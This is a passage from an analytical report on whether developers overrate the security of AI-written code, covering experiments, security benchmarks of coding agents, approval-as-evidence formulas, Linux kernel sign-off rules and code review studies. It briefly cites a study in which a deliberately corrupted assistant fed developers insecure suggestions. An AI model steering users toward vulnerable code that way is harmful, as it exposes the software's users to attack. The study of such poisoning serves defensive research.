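Access to documentation isn't enough either, because a warning helps only developers who find it and realise that it applies to their code. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, the people without Copilot could search the web, but none of them added hostname verification.

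### Knowing too little to notice

Recognising a vulnerability takes much the same knowledge as avoiding it. A developer who has never heard of hostname verification won't ask for it, write it, or notice that it's missing. This lack of knowledge would explain overconfidence with or without an assistant, which is an advantage over explanations that apply only to AI.

Some engineers in the interviews described such gaps. One had heard of SQL injection but said he wouldn't know how to test for it. Another said of the AI, "It should know about these things better than me." Trusting the AI is a natural and sometimes reasonable response to not knowing, but it leaves nobody to notice when the AI is wrong.

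The Leiden researchers also asked people how good they were at writing secure code with and without AI. Overall, 20% thought they were better with it, 24% thought worse, and 56% saw no difference. Among students and people still learning, nobody claimed to be advanced without AI, but 23% did with it. In the most experienced group, 70% called themselves advanced without AI and 10% with it.

Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that this might be the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. They report a correlation of 0.94 between experience and self-rated skill without AI, and of almost zero (−0.028) with it. Both figures are less solid than they look, because they can be reproduced from the average ratings of the six experience groups in the published table and so seem to rest on six data points rather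 than 105 people. The most experienced group apparently had only ten members.

The researchers also didn't examine anyone's code, so they couldn't tell whether beginners overrate their skill with AI or really write safer code with its help. The Gemini experiment slightly supports the second possibility, because people without security experience gained more from the paid version.

Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since some engineers in the observed sessions discussed a risk and then overlooked it. General security experience doesn't reliably help either, as freelancers who reported it did no better in the Gemini study. The engineer who caught the profile flaw knew something more specific, that a profile update needs a permission check, and thought of it at the right moment. However, it is easy to conclude afterwards that whoever found a flaw had the right knowledge. A better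 test would measure what developers know before they start and see whether that predicts which flaws they catch.

### Less checking when the assistant is usually right

Checking code is tedious when it rarely turns up a problem. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites research on automation that found people tend to trust automated output too much. This tendency often grows when a system performs well on average, which makes people more likely to miss its occasional failures.

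The problem is worse for security because developers rarely find out that they were wrong. Suppose an assistant writes 100 functions, of which 95 work and 70 are secure. The developer soon discovers the five that fail, because the program crashes or gives a wrong answer. The 30 insecure ones mostly cause no trouble until somebody attacks them. To the developer, the assistant was right 95 times out of 100, so it would be natural to become less cautious.

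The researchers report that interview participants trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally, and the tool did not indicate that security-critical code needed more care. One engineer was an exception, and was happy to let the AI set up a new project but refused to use it for debugging. In a separate experiment, Oh and colleagues (2023) found that developers often accepted insecure suggestions from a deliberately corrupted assistant.

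None of this directly shows that good performance makes developers check less for security. The engineers used one assistant for one short session, so the researchers couldn't observe whether their checking declined as they got used to it. Developers who accepted a bad suggestion may equally never have known what to look for. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies how often the assistant is right and measures whether developers miss more of the same flaws when it is usually reliable.

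Even if the effect is real, a better assistant can still lead to more secure programs. Suppose 30 of 100 functions are insecure and the developer catches half of them, leaving 15. If a better assistant writes only 10 insecure functions, the finished code is more secure even if the developer stops checking altogether and all 10 get through. In that case, the developer's approval adds nothing to the code's security.

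## Do the findings hold for current models and coding agents?

None of the experiments that compared developers with and without an AI assistant used a model released in 2026. The students at Stanford and New York University used versions of Codex, which is several generations old. Mousavi and colleagues published their experiment in July 2026, but GPT-4o was the newest model available for Copilot during their sessions. Researchers tested GPT-4o as a current model for *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* in October 2024, and by September 2025 they had replaced it with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Jost and colleagues compared the free version of Gemini with Gemini Advanced, which Google launched in 2024.

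The engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* used a coding agent, but the study had no control group. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that measures both the security of code and developers' confidence in it when the developers use a coding agent or a 2026 model. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed thousands of sessions with coding agents, but still cites the Stanford experiment for the claim that assistants make developers more confident.

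There are recent measurements of how secure the models' code is, so that half of the question can be updated.

### How often do current models write insecure code?

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tests language models on 80 short coding tasks. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), each task can be solved with a secure or an insecure method, and Veracode's own scanner checks which one the model used. The prompts don't mention security, and the models are tested without the tools that a coding agent has.

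In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the models passed an average of 56% of the security tests, although nearly all of their code was syntactically correct. The average in the first report was 55%, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Of the 11 new models, GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%.

The average depends heavily on which tasks Veracode chose. Its tests cover four types of vulnerability, and the models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection and 87% of those for choosing a sound encryption algorithm. But they passed only 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker's input ends up in a program's log and can forge entries there. A test with only the first two types would have given an average of about 85%, and one with only the last two about 14%. (The contrast resembles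 the Gemini experiment, where fewer of the assisted programs had SQL injection but most still allowed cross-site scripting.)

Some of the published averages are also hard to reconcile. Coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so the overall average can't be 56% if every model belongs to one of those groups. The 56% figure may cover an older and larger set of models, but Veracode doesn't explain the difference in its release. The change from 55% to 56% therefore shows little beyond the lack of a large improvement in the average. Veracode also has a commercial interest in poor results, and it recommends its own products at the end of the release.

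In an academic study, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. They made three tasks from each of 150 vulnerabilities in real software by removing only the affected functions, the whole files, or a large part of the project. An agent then had to write the missing code from a description of what it should do, which did not mention security.

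Hidden functional tests checked whether the new code worked, and hidden security tests replayed an attack against the running program. A replayed attack is stronger evidence than a scanner report because it either succeeds or fails.

Across six agents, 74% to 91% of the solutions worked, but only 16% to 25% both worked and withstood the attacks. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on this combined measure, at 25.1%, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 24.7%. About 89% of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions worked, so roughly 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised its combined score to 46%, but raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only one percentage point.

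These failure rates don't represent everyday coding, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult vulnerabilities for most of the scenarios, favouring large projects and fixes that touched many lines. Every task also covers a place where the software had already been vulnerable. The original code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security test for a case to be included, so the developers who wrote it would have scored zero. The results show that agents often write insecure code in such places, but not that they do so more often than people.

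Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max was one of the six models and also helped write the tests. It ranked in the middle. Anthropic's safety filter rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, which may make its code look slightly worse than it was.

### Why is the rate so much lower in real conversations?

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT, a collection of developers' real conversations with an assistant. The researchers ran several scanners over the code, then checked the warnings by hand. They confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, about 2% of the total. They concluded that the AI's code was about as likely to be vulnerable as code developers write themselves.

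The 2% is probably too low. Vulnerabilities that the scanners missed never reached the manual check, and many of the snippets lacked the surrounding program, which makes a vulnerability harder to confirm. The conversations also predate the current models.

Most of the gap between 2% and the benchmark results probably comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose five in every 100 functions do something an attacker could abuse, and an assistant gets half of those wrong. Its failure rate would be 50% on a benchmark made up entirely of such functions, but 2.5% across all functions. A developer about to approve a change needs to know how many of these functions it contains, and neither figure gives that.

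Baumann and colleagues have the best data on coding agents in ordinary use. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to record their work. They ran a scanner on the software before and after each commit and counted the new security findings. When the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, there were 0.47 new findings per 1,000 added lines. The rate was 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote all of it.

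The almost fourfold difference between agent-written and human-written code may not be due to the agents. Developers choose when to use an agent, and they may use one more often for web applications or quick prototypes, where a scanner reports more findings. Also, nobody checked each finding by hand.

The size of the commits is another reason for caution. The rate over all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that average pools the three kinds of commit by lines, commits written almost entirely by agents held at most about 6% of the added lines, even though they came from 41% of the sessions. The human-only commits must then have been very large, and people rarely type that much. Some of those lines may be copied libraries or generated files, which would make the human-only rate lower than the rate for code people write by hand.

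Current models still often write insecure code on tasks where security mistakes are possible, so an approver can't assume that newer models have solved the problem. But no single rate can replace those from the older experiments.

### Would better models remove the overconfidence?

Suppose models improve and the share of secure programs rises from 50% to 90%. Suppose also that developers call 90% of programs secure both before and after the improvement, and that their answers are unrelated to which programs are secure.

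| Out of 100 programs | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 50 | 90 |
| Called secure by the developer | 90 | 90 |
| Average overconfidence | 40 points | None |
| Insecure programs called secure | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |

With the better model, the developers are perfectly calibrated as a group, but they still accept nine out of ten insecure programs, so their discrimination is still zero. Users get nine insecure programs instead of 45 only because the model improved.

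This makes it risky to use the size of an old overconfidence gap to predict the gap for a new model, which could be larger or smaller. A future experiment might find no overconfidence because the code had become more secure, even if developers were no better at judging it. Part of the overconfidence in an older experiment may likewise have come from a weak model. It would be more useful to compare, across models, how well people tell secure code from insecure code.

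Developers' confidence probably won't stay fixed, though. If they take working code as a sign of secure code, as the engineers' comments about testing suggest, their confidence will rise as models get better at writing code that works. In the benchmark, about 89 of 100 solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol worked, and 25 were also secure. A developer who assumed that every working solution was secure would be wrong in about 64 cases. A model that produced as many secure solutions but fewer working ones would cause fewer of these mistakes.

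Real developers may be more careful than that, and these tasks are unusually hard. But the example shows that a better model can increase overconfidence if it improves at writing working code faster than it improves at writing secure code.

### Are rarer mistakes harder to catch?

In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Reading code differs because the reader also has to work out what the program does, and there seems to be no direct test of this effect on people who review AI-written code. But there are two reasons to expect a similar effect in code review.

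False alarms make up a larger share of a developer's suspicions when insecure code is rarer. Suppose a developer suspects 60% of the insecure functions they read and 5% of the secure ones. If 50 out of 100 functions are insecure, the developer has 30 justified suspicions and two or three unjustified ones. If only two are insecure, they have about one justified suspicion and five unjustified ones. Because most of their investigations would then turn up nothing wrong, the developer might start ignoring weaker suspicions, including some that would have led to a real flaw.

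The other reason is that the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. Wu and colleagues found that agents did best on memory safety, where the protection is usually a check inside the code they are writing, but they still secured only 34% of those tasks. They did worst where the program needed a rule that nobody had stated, such as which information to withhold, securing less than 1% of those tasks. If models continue to improve mainly on memory safety, reviewers will be left with missing rules, which are especially hard to notice.

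Suppose a developer catches 80% of visible mistakes but only 10% of missing rules. An older model writes 100 functions, of which 30 contain a visible mistake and 20 lack a necessary rule. The developer catches 24 of the visible mistakes and two of the missing rules, or 52% of the flaws. A better model leaves two visible mistakes and 18 missing rules, and the same developer, with the same skill and attention, catches between three and four of the 20, or 17%. Fewer flaws get through (about 17 instead of 24), but the developer's review removes a much smaller share of the flaws in the model's code.

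The numbers are made up, and better models might also learn the unstated rules. But the example shows why a developer's record with an older assistant may not reliably predict how much they will catch with a newer one.

### More code per decision

The New York students judged a few lines at a time, but a developer with a coding agent often sees a finished change. In the benchmark, the missing code averaged 155 lines for the smallest version of the task, 1,782 for the middle one and 4,120 for the largest. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 26 minutes, five hours and more than 11 hours respectively. Few people will spend a working day reading code an agent wrote.

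Longer changes are also more likely to contain mistakes. At the scanner rate for agent-written code, and if findings are spread at random, a 50-line change has about a 2% chance of containing at least one new finding, and a 1,000-line change has about a 37% chance. If the agent made half as many mistakes per line, the chance for the 1,000-line change would still be about 21%. So if changes get longer, each approval can cover more risk than before even when the code is safer per line.

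In one attempt from the benchmark, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild part of a Java application that imports data from an uploaded archive. It read 11 related files, wrote a class of 207 lines, compiled the program and wrote its own test. After finding and fixing a problem with damaged archives, it expanded the test to 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had used the default reader for YAML, a text format for structured data. That reader lets an uploaded file specify which kinds of Java object the program should create, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted reader and passed both sets of tests.

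The mistake is one call in 207 lines, and the rest of the work looks diligent because the agent tested its code, found a bug and fixed it.

Agents also look for patterns to follow in the existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) raises the possibility that they reproduce an old vulnerability in new code. Such a flaw could be harder to spot, because a reviewer may assume that code matching the rest of the project is correct.

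The same paper describes developers as handing over whole tasks and reviewing a shrinking share of the changes. The session data support the claim about handing over whole tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than 50% in recent months. The developers studied are early adopters who chose to share their sessions, so the figure for developers in general may be lower.

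It's harder to tell how much of the code developers read, since the logs record what they typed and committed. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code and 56% when they shared the writing with it. The researchers point out that the higher rate could mean better code or less scrutiny.

These developers still corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and they did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly everything. But most of these responses could have been about features that didn't work or looked wrong, and the study doesn't show how many concerned security. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. So if a request doesn't say who may edit a profile, the agent will probably decide without asking.

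All this could raise or lower developers' confidence. Developers who have barely read the code may be less willing to call it secure, and in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment people gave more neutral answers after using Copilot. But an agent that reports 33 passing checks gives them a reason to be confident. A developer who reads little of the code has to base their belief in it mostly on trust in the agent. That would weaken the distinction between trusting the assistant and trusting one's own finished program, because the developer's own review would contribute so little to their trust in the program.

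## How much does a developer's approval tell us about security?

People who use a program usually can't inspect its code, but they may know that a developer approved it. That approval tells them little about the program's security if developers approve insecure code as often as secure code.

### Approval as a test result

Let *v* be the share of proposed changes that contain a vulnerability. Let *a* be the chance that the developer approves a vulnerable change, and *b* the chance that they approve a secure one. A perfect approver would have *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.

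Vulnerable changes that the developer approves make up *va* of all changes. Secure changes make up 1 − *v* of the total, so secure changes that the developer approves make up (1 − *v*)*b*. Dividing the vulnerable approvals by all approvals gives the chance that an approved change is vulnerable:

P(vulnerable | approved) = va / (va + (1 − v)b)

The three developers in this table are hypothetical and illustrate the formula. Each looks at 100 changes, 40 of which are vulnerable (*v* = 0.40).

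| Developer | a | b | Vulnerable changes approved | Secure changes approved | Vulnerable share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.3 | 0.9 | 12 | 54 | 18% |
| Lenient | 0.8 | 0.9 | 32 | 54 | 37% |
| Misled | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36 | 42 | 46% |

If the careful developer approves a change, the probability that it is vulnerable falls from 40% to 18%. If the lenient developer approves it, the probability only falls to 37%, so we learn very little. Changes that the misled developer approves are more likely to be vulnerable than the average change, so this developer's approval is a bad sign. A developer could be misled in this way by a preference for short, simple code, since the checks that make a program secure also make it longer.

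The formula is simpler with odds. Before approval, the odds that a change is vulnerable are 40 to 60, and approval multiplies them by *a*/*b*. This ratio is 1/3 for the careful developer, 8/9 for the lenient one and 9/7 for the misled one. If a developer rejects half of the secure changes and half of the vulnerable ones, their approval leaves the odds unchanged, even though they may look strict.

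A good record of approvals doesn't prove that a developer is good at spotting vulnerabilities, either. If only 2% of changes were vulnerable, over 98% of the changes the lenient developer approved would be secure, but 98% were already secure before the developer looked at them.

### Approving whatever works

Some developers approve code if it runs and passes its tests. The Stanford results allow a rough estimate of *a* and *b* for this rule, because Perry and colleagues recorded whether each answer worked and whether it was secure.

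The estimate below leaves out the C task, where many people solved an easier problem, and the answers whose security the raters couldn't judge. It counts partially secure answers as vulnerable. On the other four tasks, people with the assistant gave 24 fully secure answers, of which 18 worked, and 82 vulnerable ones, of which 54 worked. A developer who approved exactly the answers that work would therefore approve 75% of the secure answers (*b* = 0.75) and 66% of the vulnerable ones (*a* = 0.66). Vulnerable answers made up 77% of all the answers and would make up 75% of the approved ones.

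In the control group, the same rule would have reduced the vulnerable share from 57% to 47%. This more useful result might mean that working code is a better sign of security when people write it themselves. But only 14 people supplied those answers, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

### More changes can mean more vulnerabilities

The formula gives the risk for one approved change, but the number of vulnerabilities that reach users also depends on how many changes there are. If each vulnerable change contains one vulnerability, the number released is the number of changes times *va*.

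Suppose the careful developer reviews 100 changes a month and lets 12 vulnerabilities through. The team then adopts a better coding agent, which halves *v* to 0.20 but triples the number of changes to 300. If the developer reviews as carefully as before, the vulnerable share of approved changes falls from 18% to 8%, but the number of vulnerabilities released rises from 12 to 18.

The developer will probably be less careful, because they now have three times as many changes to read. If *a* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 30 vulnerabilities are released. Each approval would still be more reassuring than it was with the old tool (12% against 18%), but the software would gain vulnerabilities more than twice as fast.

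### When does a stricter standard help?

Some overconfident developers can correct for their overconfidence by approving only the changes they are very sure of, but this doesn't work for others.

Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, say how sure they are that each of 100 changes is secure. Both are 95% sure of 50 changes, 85% sure of 30 and 75% sure of 20. Their average confidence is 88%, but only 60 of the changes are secure, so both are overconfident by 28 percentage points.

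However, Ana tends to be more confident in the secure changes. Of the 40 vulnerable changes, five are in the group she is 95% sure of, 18 are in the 85% group and 17 are in the 75% group. Ben's confidence is unrelated to whether a change is secure, so 40% of the changes in each of his groups are vulnerable.

| Confidence required for approval | Changes approved | Vulnerable changes Ana approves | Vulnerable changes Ben approves |
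|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 100 | 40 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
| At least 85% | 80 | 23 (29%) | 32 (40%) |
| At least 95% | 50 | 5 (10%) | 20 (40%) |

Ana is poorly calibrated: her confidence is too high, but a stricter threshold makes her approval much more informative. No threshold helps Ben, whose problem is discrimination, because his confidence doesn't separate secure code from vulnerable code. He releases fewer vulnerabilities when he approves only 50 changes, but he would do equally well by choosing 50 at random. If a developer were surer of vulnerable code than of secure code, a stricter threshold would increase the share of approved changes that are vulnerable.

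So telling developers to be less confident could help people like Ana. Ben needs a better way of telling secure code from insecure code.

### Are real developers more like Ana or Ben?

We can't answer this from the experiments. In Mousavi and colleagues' secure-connection task, 17 of the 22 developers without Copilot called their code secure. If we treat that answer as approval, *a* is 0.77. But nobody wrote secure code, so we can't estimate *b*. It also means that *v* = 1, so the formula gives 100% whatever *a* and *b* are.

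We can still work out how useful such approvals could be at best. Suppose these developers would have recognised every secure program (*b* = 1), and 40% of the changes they judged were vulnerable. An approved change would then have a 34% chance of being vulnerable, down from 40%. Even if *a* is 0.57, the low end of the confidence interval, the chance only falls to 28%. This assumes that developers would approve other vulnerable code as readily as they did here. That may be too pessimistic, because this code lacked a check that few developers seem to know about.

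The Stanford experiment at least had some secure answers to compare with the insecure ones. On three of the five tasks, assisted participants who wrote insecure code were more confident than those who wrote secure code, which resembles the case of the misled developer. But the largest gap was 0.69 points, on the folder task, where only four assisted participants wrote secure code. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, that gap is only about one standard error.

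These figures also compare different people, while the example of Ana and Ben is about how one person ranks many changes. Comparisons between people are more relevant to choosing an approver, but the little evidence we have is discouraging. In the Gemini experiment, freelancers who believed in their own security skills did not write more secure code than the others.

### What a signature certifies in the Linux kernel

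Approval also identifies someone who is responsible for the change. This can be valuable even if the person is no good at spotting vulnerabilities.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, formally sign off on each patch (a proposed change) with a line that starts with "Signed-off-by" and gives the submitter's name. According to *Sign your work*, in the kernel's documentation, the line certifies that the person wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to pass it on as open-source code.

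The full statement is the Developer's Certificate of Origin. LTSI, a Linux Foundation project that uses the same certificate, lists the conditions in its *Signed-Off-By Process*. For example, contributors can certify that they created the work at least in part and have the right to submit it under the stated licence. If they built on earlier work, they can certify that, to the best of their knowledge, its licence allows this.

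The certificate comes from a legal dispute. As the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* explains, SCO Group claimed in the early 2000s that the kernel contained its code without permission. The kernel's maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, wanted contributors to vouch for their right to submit code, and wanted a record of who had submitted what. Contributors who sign the certificate do not vouch that their patch is secure or even that it works.

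The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally make that certification. It also requires the person who submits the patch to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers can reject the patch without detailed review. Maintainers can also ask for a more detailed explanation or extra testing. The guidelines justify special rules partly on the grounds that tools can increase the number of contributions while reviewers' time remains scarce.

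Requiring developers to defend their code is better than asking how confident they are, because a maintainer can test whether they understand it by asking a question. This should expose contributors who haven't read their patches, but it won't reliably expose vulnerabilities. For example, a developer could explain every line of a function that updates a user's profile without noticing that it never checks whether the profile belongs to the person making the request.

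The rules for AI-assisted bug fixes require more than an explanation. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to write a reproducer (code that triggers the bug) and then verify that its fix works. It must also state what it couldn't build or test, and leave it to a human to send the fix. These steps give the human some evidence for judging the fix, but a fix that stops one bug can still introduce a vulnerability.

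### Should a patch say that AI helped to write it?

A September 2026 copy of the Linux kernel's AI rules asked contributors to add the line "Assisted-by: LLM", but the current version doesn't. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), maintainers agreed on 8 October to drop the tag. Of 18,533 recent changes, 1,884 (about 10%) had carried it.

Jeff Layton, a kernel developer, had proposed removing the tag in July. He argued that it provided little useful information and that not everyone used it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied on the kernel's mailing list that he wanted to keep it as a signal that a patch needs a different kind of evaluation (Greg KH, 2026). He later supported the removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created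 Linux, wants contributors to understand their code and opposes rules about which tools they may use.

In the formula, the tag was information about *v*. If AI-assisted patches contain vulnerabilities more often, maintainers should start with a higher *v* when they see the tag, even if they know nothing about the contributor's judgment. But this requires contributors to use the tag consistently. If many don't, the untagged patches will include AI-assisted code, and a maintainer who reviews them less carefully may be making a mistake.

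Dropping the tag did not change who is responsible. Under the guidelines, contributors should still describe, in the message that accompanies the patch, the tools they used.

### Does responsibility make people more careful?

If developers know that others will trace a vulnerability back to them, they have a reason to check their code. This may well help those who skip checks out of haste, but it won't help those who don't know what to look for.

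Fear of blame can also make people reject more code without making them better at telling which code is vulnerable. Suppose the lenient developer from the first table becomes nervous and approves half as many changes of each kind, so that *a* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and *b* from 0.9 to 0.45. The ratio *a*/*b* is still 8/9, so 37% of the approved changes are still vulnerable.

Developers probably have less incentive to avoid security problems than other problems. A developer who delays a release hears about it the same week, but a vulnerability may not be discovered until years later, when the developer has left the company, if it is discovered at all.

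A developer's signature on a change is useful once someone finds a mistake in it, even if signing didn't prevent the mistake. Other people know whom to ask about the code, and they can look for the same mistake in that developer's other changes. These are good reasons to want a name on every change, but they don't show that a signed change is secure.

### What human approvers do well

The best argument for human approval is that developers often know things that aren't in the code or the request. They may know that one field contains medical information, or that only managers should be able to see a certain page. Coding agents do very badly when security depends on a rule that nobody has stated, and tests won't catch a violation unless someone has written one for that rule. A developer who knows the rule has a chance of noticing that the code breaks it.

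People are also good at noticing when code doesn't do what they asked for. Participant 1045 in the Stanford experiment wanted a C function that turns a number into text with commas, but got JavaScript. The participant added "function in c" to the prompt and got working C code without the commas, then added "with commas" and got a correct answer. Without this review, the program would have been useless.

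But the participant's tests missed three other problems. The program reserved too little memory for the character that marks the end of the text, could exceed the range of an integer, and didn't check whether the library functions it called had succeeded. The participant's approval was good evidence that the function worked on ordinary numbers, but not that it was secure.

The formula may also understate the value of some developers' approval because it counts all vulnerabilities equally. A developer who misses many minor flaws but reliably stops anything that would expose customers' passwords could have a high *a* and still prevent most of the harm. None of the experiments with AI assistants measured whether developers were more likely to doubt code with the most serious vulnerabilities.

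Even the lenient developer's review helps a little. They reject eight of the 40 vulnerable changes and six of the 60 secure ones. Rejecting 14 changes at random would stop between five and six vulnerable ones on average, so the developer's judgment accounts for only two or three of the eight. Whether the review is worth the time depends on how much damage those two or three changes would have done.

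## Can a second reviewer catch what the author missed?

Many software teams require a colleague of the author to approve a change. The colleague didn't write the request to the assistant or spend time getting the program to work, so they may question things that the author takes for granted. But they usually know less about what the change is for. And if an assistant wrote the code, the author was already reviewing code they hadn't written, so the colleague repeats the same kind of check.

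### How often do reviewers find a planted vulnerability?

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The researchers told them the study was about code review and didn't mention security.

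For 80 participants, the change contained an SQL injection vulnerability. For the other 66, the program accepted an amount from the user without checking it, so a negative number would give the user an unfair benefit. For example, if a program subtracts the requested days from a balance, asking for −5 days adds five. After the review, the researchers revealed that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked participants who hadn't found it to look again.

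| | SQL injection (80 people) | Missing check (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

(The paper's text gives 18% instead of 21% for the missing check, which doesn't match the counts in its own table.)

Both vulnerabilities come from trusting the user's input, and neither takes specialist knowledge to fix. SQL injection looks familiar, and one participant called it a "school example", but nothing in the code looks wrong when an input check is missing. Two thirds of the reviewers didn't find the missing check even when they knew the code had a vulnerability.

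The participants seem to have taken the task seriously, since 76 of them found an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted in the same code. Eight of those who never found the missing check said they had mistaken that bug for the vulnerability.

### What happens when reviewers know to look for security problems?

In the 2021 experiment, the warning came after a first review, so some people may have found the flaw just because they read the code twice. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Less is More* by giving groups different instructions from the start. They had 150 people review 160 lines of Java that register users for a website.

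The code had two vulnerabilities. When a database command failed, the program wrote the whole command to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also hashed passwords with MD5, an old method fast enough to let attackers try huge numbers of guesses.

| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
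| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the instruction raised the share that reviewers found from 12% to 54%, which is about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues write that it made detection eight times as likely, but the roughly eightfold increase was in the odds of detection.

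Adding a checklist to the instruction made no significant difference, although both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws. Apparently the instruction was enough to get people to think about security, and those who still missed a flaw mostly needed something other than a reminder. Those who missed the MD5 flaw most often said they lacked knowledge or experience, while those who missed the log flaw most often said they had overlooked it.

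The only person who found the password in the log without being asked to look for security problems worked at a bank that sends out warnings about logging sensitive information. Another experienced reviewer could easily lack such specific knowledge.

Some of the people without the instruction didn't think security was their job. One assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". Others concentrated on the structure and readability of the code. This fits *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), which is based on interviews with 10 developers and a survey of 182. Most didn't immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review.

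### How far do these detection rates apply?

Every participant in the two experiments reviewed vulnerable code. The results therefore show how often reviewers miss a vulnerability, but not how often they object to secure code, and we need both to work out how much an approval should raise our confidence in the code. Reviewers who have just heard that the researchers are interested in security might object more often to any code, secure or not. Since the instruction helped people find specific flaws, it probably improved their judgment, but the experiment can't show how many more false alarms it caused.

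The participants were also volunteers, and 357 of the 522 who opened the second experiment didn't finish it. If the people who stayed were unusually interested in code review, ordinary reviewers may do worse. On the other hand, a colleague may do better than the participants, who were reviewing an unfamiliar program for a study, because a colleague knows the project and may have to live with the consequences. The researchers wrote the code for both experiments, so the rates may not apply to AI-written code.

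Neither experiment was designed to test whether reviewers' confidence matched what they found, and the few hints available suggest both underconfidence and overconfidence. In the 2021 experiment, three people who reported the SQL injection after the warning said they had noticed it earlier but hadn't been sure it was a problem. The eight who mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability believed they had found it and may have stopped looking.

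Studies of real projects give mixed evidence on whether review improves security. Braz and colleagues cite research on more than 3,000 open-source projects that concluded code review reduces security bugs. They also cite a study of Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, that contradicted earlier findings that more reviewers lead to more secure code. One possible reason is that teams assign more reviewers to risky changes, which would make extra reviewers look useless or even harmful when they are helping.

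Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, studied people who reviewed a web application specifically for security. According to Braz and colleagues, the study found that the reviewers were not very effective and that a team would need several of them to find a vulnerability, which could make manual review too expensive. Adding reviewers helps only if they catch vulnerabilities that the others miss.

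### When are two approvals better than one?

Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss half of the vulnerabilities. If their misses are independent, the reviewer also misses half of what the author missed, so 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the vulnerabilities get through. If they miss exactly the same ones, 50% get through, just as they would without a reviewer.

Most pairs are probably somewhere in between, because some vulnerabilities are harder for nearly everyone to find. Suppose a project has 100 vulnerabilities, of which 50 are visible in the code and 50 are missing checks. The author catches 90% of the visible ones and 10% of the missing checks, which leaves five visible vulnerabilities and 45 missing checks. The table shows three possible reviewers, each of whom would catch 50 of the 100 alone.

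| What the reviewer catches | Caught among the 50 that the author missed | Left after both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of each kind | 25 | 25 |
| 90% of visible flaws, 10% of missing checks | 9 | 41 |
| 10% of visible flaws, 90% of missing checks | 41 | 9 |

A reviewer with the same strengths as the author catches only nine of the remaining 50 vulnerabilities, or 18%, even though they never talk to the author and would catch half of all vulnerabilities on their own. The author has already fixed most of the flaws that this reviewer is good at finding. A reviewer with the opposite strengths does much better than the 25% calculation suggests, which is a good reason to choose a reviewer who knows different things from the author.

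In the first experiment by Braz and colleagues, 35% of participants missed the SQL injection and 79% missed the unchecked number. At those rates, two participants picked at random and reviewing the code separately would both miss the SQL injection about 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35) and the unchecked number about 62% of the time (0.79 × 0.79). Two colleagues at the same company would probably both miss a flaw more often than this, because they may have taken the same training and picked up the same habits.

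In the second experiment, extra reviewers would have been a poor substitute for the security instruction. It would take about four people without the instruction to match one person with it on MD5, and about 20 on the password in the log. The second number is very uncertain because only one of the 33 people without the instruction found that flaw.
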